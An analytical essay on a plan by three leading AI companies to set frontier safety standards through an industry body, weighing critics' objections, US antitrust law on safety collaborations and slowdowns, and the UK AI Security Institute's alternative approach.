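The best argument for the companies' plan is that no public body is ready to do the work. The US testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Skilled evaluators have increasingly moved to private companies, and large-scale tests need a lot of computing power. Formal standards bodies are also slow. Europe's first harmonised AI standard took about 41 months from request to legal effect, enough time for a body that updates its tests every quarter to do so 13 times.

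As with the European standards, that argument supports letting the companies supply staff, computers and test designs, but gives much less support to letting them decide how much risk is acceptable.

In a blog post on 13 September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few companies writing them, and questioned "whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere competes with all three companies, so Gomez would benefit if the plan failed. But the evidence supports his complaint about participation better than his use of the word "cartel". All the reporting so far describes three companies designing rules that may later apply to others, whereas FINRA reserves seats for small brokers. Nobody has published evidence that the labs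 have fixed prices or divided up customers.

Meta's objection is almost the opposite. Zuckerberg argued in September that labs already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). An unsafe product can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. The argument is weakest for harms to people who were never the company's customers, and for accidents too large for any company to pay for. By the end of the month Zuckerberg had signed the White House accord and called it "a start", so Meta does not refuse all joint work. It seems to prefer commitments that each company carries out in its own way.

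Before the Authority existed, Brookings supported a standards process on the condition that governments and civil society take part and that the result be enforceable. Its commentary points out that international standards against money laundering work because financial markets shun blacklisted countries, and that national regulators enforce the Basel III rules on bank capital. Neither example needed a world regulator. An AI standard could likewise gain force if insurers or government buyers required it. The current plan has no announced role for civil society and no announced penalty, so it fails both conditions for now. Google and Meta donate to Brookings, which discloses this under the article.

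Yoshua Bengio, who helped to write the EU code, accepted the practical reasons for starting with voluntary tests but told reporters that the move to compulsory ones needs a clear timetable, according to Kahn. Hassabis writes in his essay that formalisation would follow "quickly" once the tests are effective, but he doesn't say who would judge that. If the Authority is the judge, the companies can postpone compulsory testing by continuing to find faults with their own tests.

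### What rival developers may agree on

The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some of these, such as price-fixing, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) applies these rules to frontier AI. The hard case is an agreement to pause development, because a court could treat it as rivals restricting output, which is one of the things the Act was meant to prevent.

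The table applies the same rules to steps the labs might take. It is only a rough guide, because a court would look closely at the details of any agreement.

| What the labs agree to do | Probable position under current law |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about attacks on their systems | Lawful, since a 2015 law exempts the sharing of cyber threat information |
| Use the same test for dangerous capabilities, then decide separately what to do | Very probably lawful |
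| Use the same form and deadlines for incident reports | Very probably lawful if the reports leave out prices and product plans |
| Accept only auditors who meet published criteria | Probably lawful, but risky if the criteria shut out qualified competitors |
| Hold back every new model for 30 days of tests | Uncertain, because it delays sales but is short and has a specific purpose |
| Stop development when any lab's model passes a danger threshold | Uncertain enough that a lab would want protection from Congress first |

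(Congress wrote the 2015 law to expire after ten years, and it has needed extending since.) On this reading, the Authority could do most of what its founders reportedly want without a waiver. The companies would still have to be careful, because after the boiler and conduit cases, a standards process that rivals use to shut out a competitor can bring liability even if nobody breaks its rules. Congress also offers reduced damages to standards bodies with open and balanced procedures, but the Authority would find it hard to qualify unless it let other interests in.

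This partly explains why the founders appeared to disagree. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" in an essay that called for a slowdown. Lehane is probably right about common tests and incident forms, but Amodei has reason to be cautious about an agreement on pace. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown.

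An invented example shows why a slowdown worries antitrust officials even when the motive is good. Two labs each take in $300 million a month and spend $250 million racing each other, so each earns a $50 million profit. If both slow down, revenue falls to $280 million and spending to $150 million, and each earns $130 million. If only one slows down, it earns nothing and the other earns $150 million. Neither lab will slow down alone, which is Amodei's point. But an agreement to slow down would more than double both labs' profits even if their models were perfectly safe, and customers would wait longer for better models.

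Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, said on 15 September that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thought they were asking for barriers against new competitors, a version of the raising-rivals'-costs argument. In December 2024 he voted against withdrawing the government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors, so he isn't against all guidance on cooperation. The agencies withdrew the guidelines anyway, and labs now have less official advice than they did two years ago.

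Safety is also a weaker defence in court than it sounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because the rule of reason does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. An AI lab's claim that racing makes it careless would be close to the engineers' argument. The lab would do better to argue that a particular test makes its product more trustworthy, a benefit that competition law recognises.

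Felstead suggests that the labs ask the Justice Department to review a specific agreement and state whether it intends to sue, but the department's answer would not bind private plaintiffs. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google already face a lawsuit alleging that they agreed to reduce the quality of their products and slow their improvement. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the accord's promise of regular meetings might in effect be the waiver Amodei wanted. That promise may well reassure the companies about the current administration, but a document signed at the White House doesn't change the Sherman Act. Felstead's more durable remedy is for Congress to amend a law on joint research. The law already guarantees that courts judge the agreements it covers under the rule of reason, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. The amendment would allow temporary restrictions tied to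 a demonstrated danger.

Government oversight would also have reduced the antitrust risk. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange made its members cut their direct wires to a Dallas dealer without telling him why. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied, partly because the SEC had no power to review the decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court let the exchange fix commissions because the SEC did supervise those. That protection came from a statute, so an executive order alone could not have given it to an AI body. But a body that Congress placed under a public agency could coordinate a slowdown with much less legal risk than three companies acting alone.

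### The British alternative

In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, set out a plan to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards. Like the Authority, the institute would rely on the developers' knowledge and try to move faster than an ISO committee.

The main difference is who writes the standards. The institute's staff are government employees paid by taxpayers. Its budget is about eight times that of the US testing centre, by the Associated Press' comparison, or roughly $80 million a year, so it can check some of what developers tell it and turn down a suggestion that suits only one company. The institute could also pass its work to a formal standards body, where small firms, unions and other countries could object to a draft. The Authority's standards might never go through that stage.

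Under the British plan, developers that take part early can still shape the text before anyone else sees it, as they can with NIST's zero drafts. The government may also be reluctant to annoy AI companies that it wants to invest in Britain. If the institute published the first drafts and the developers' comments, outsiders could check for both problems.

Both projects compete with other efforts to set AI standards. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes a "cacophony" that also includes a G7 project led by Japan, the EU's AI Act, a classified US benchmarking process and principles from a UN panel. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards, and they recommend reserving seats for those governments and for public interest groups from the start. The three companies could do this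 before the launch without outside approval.
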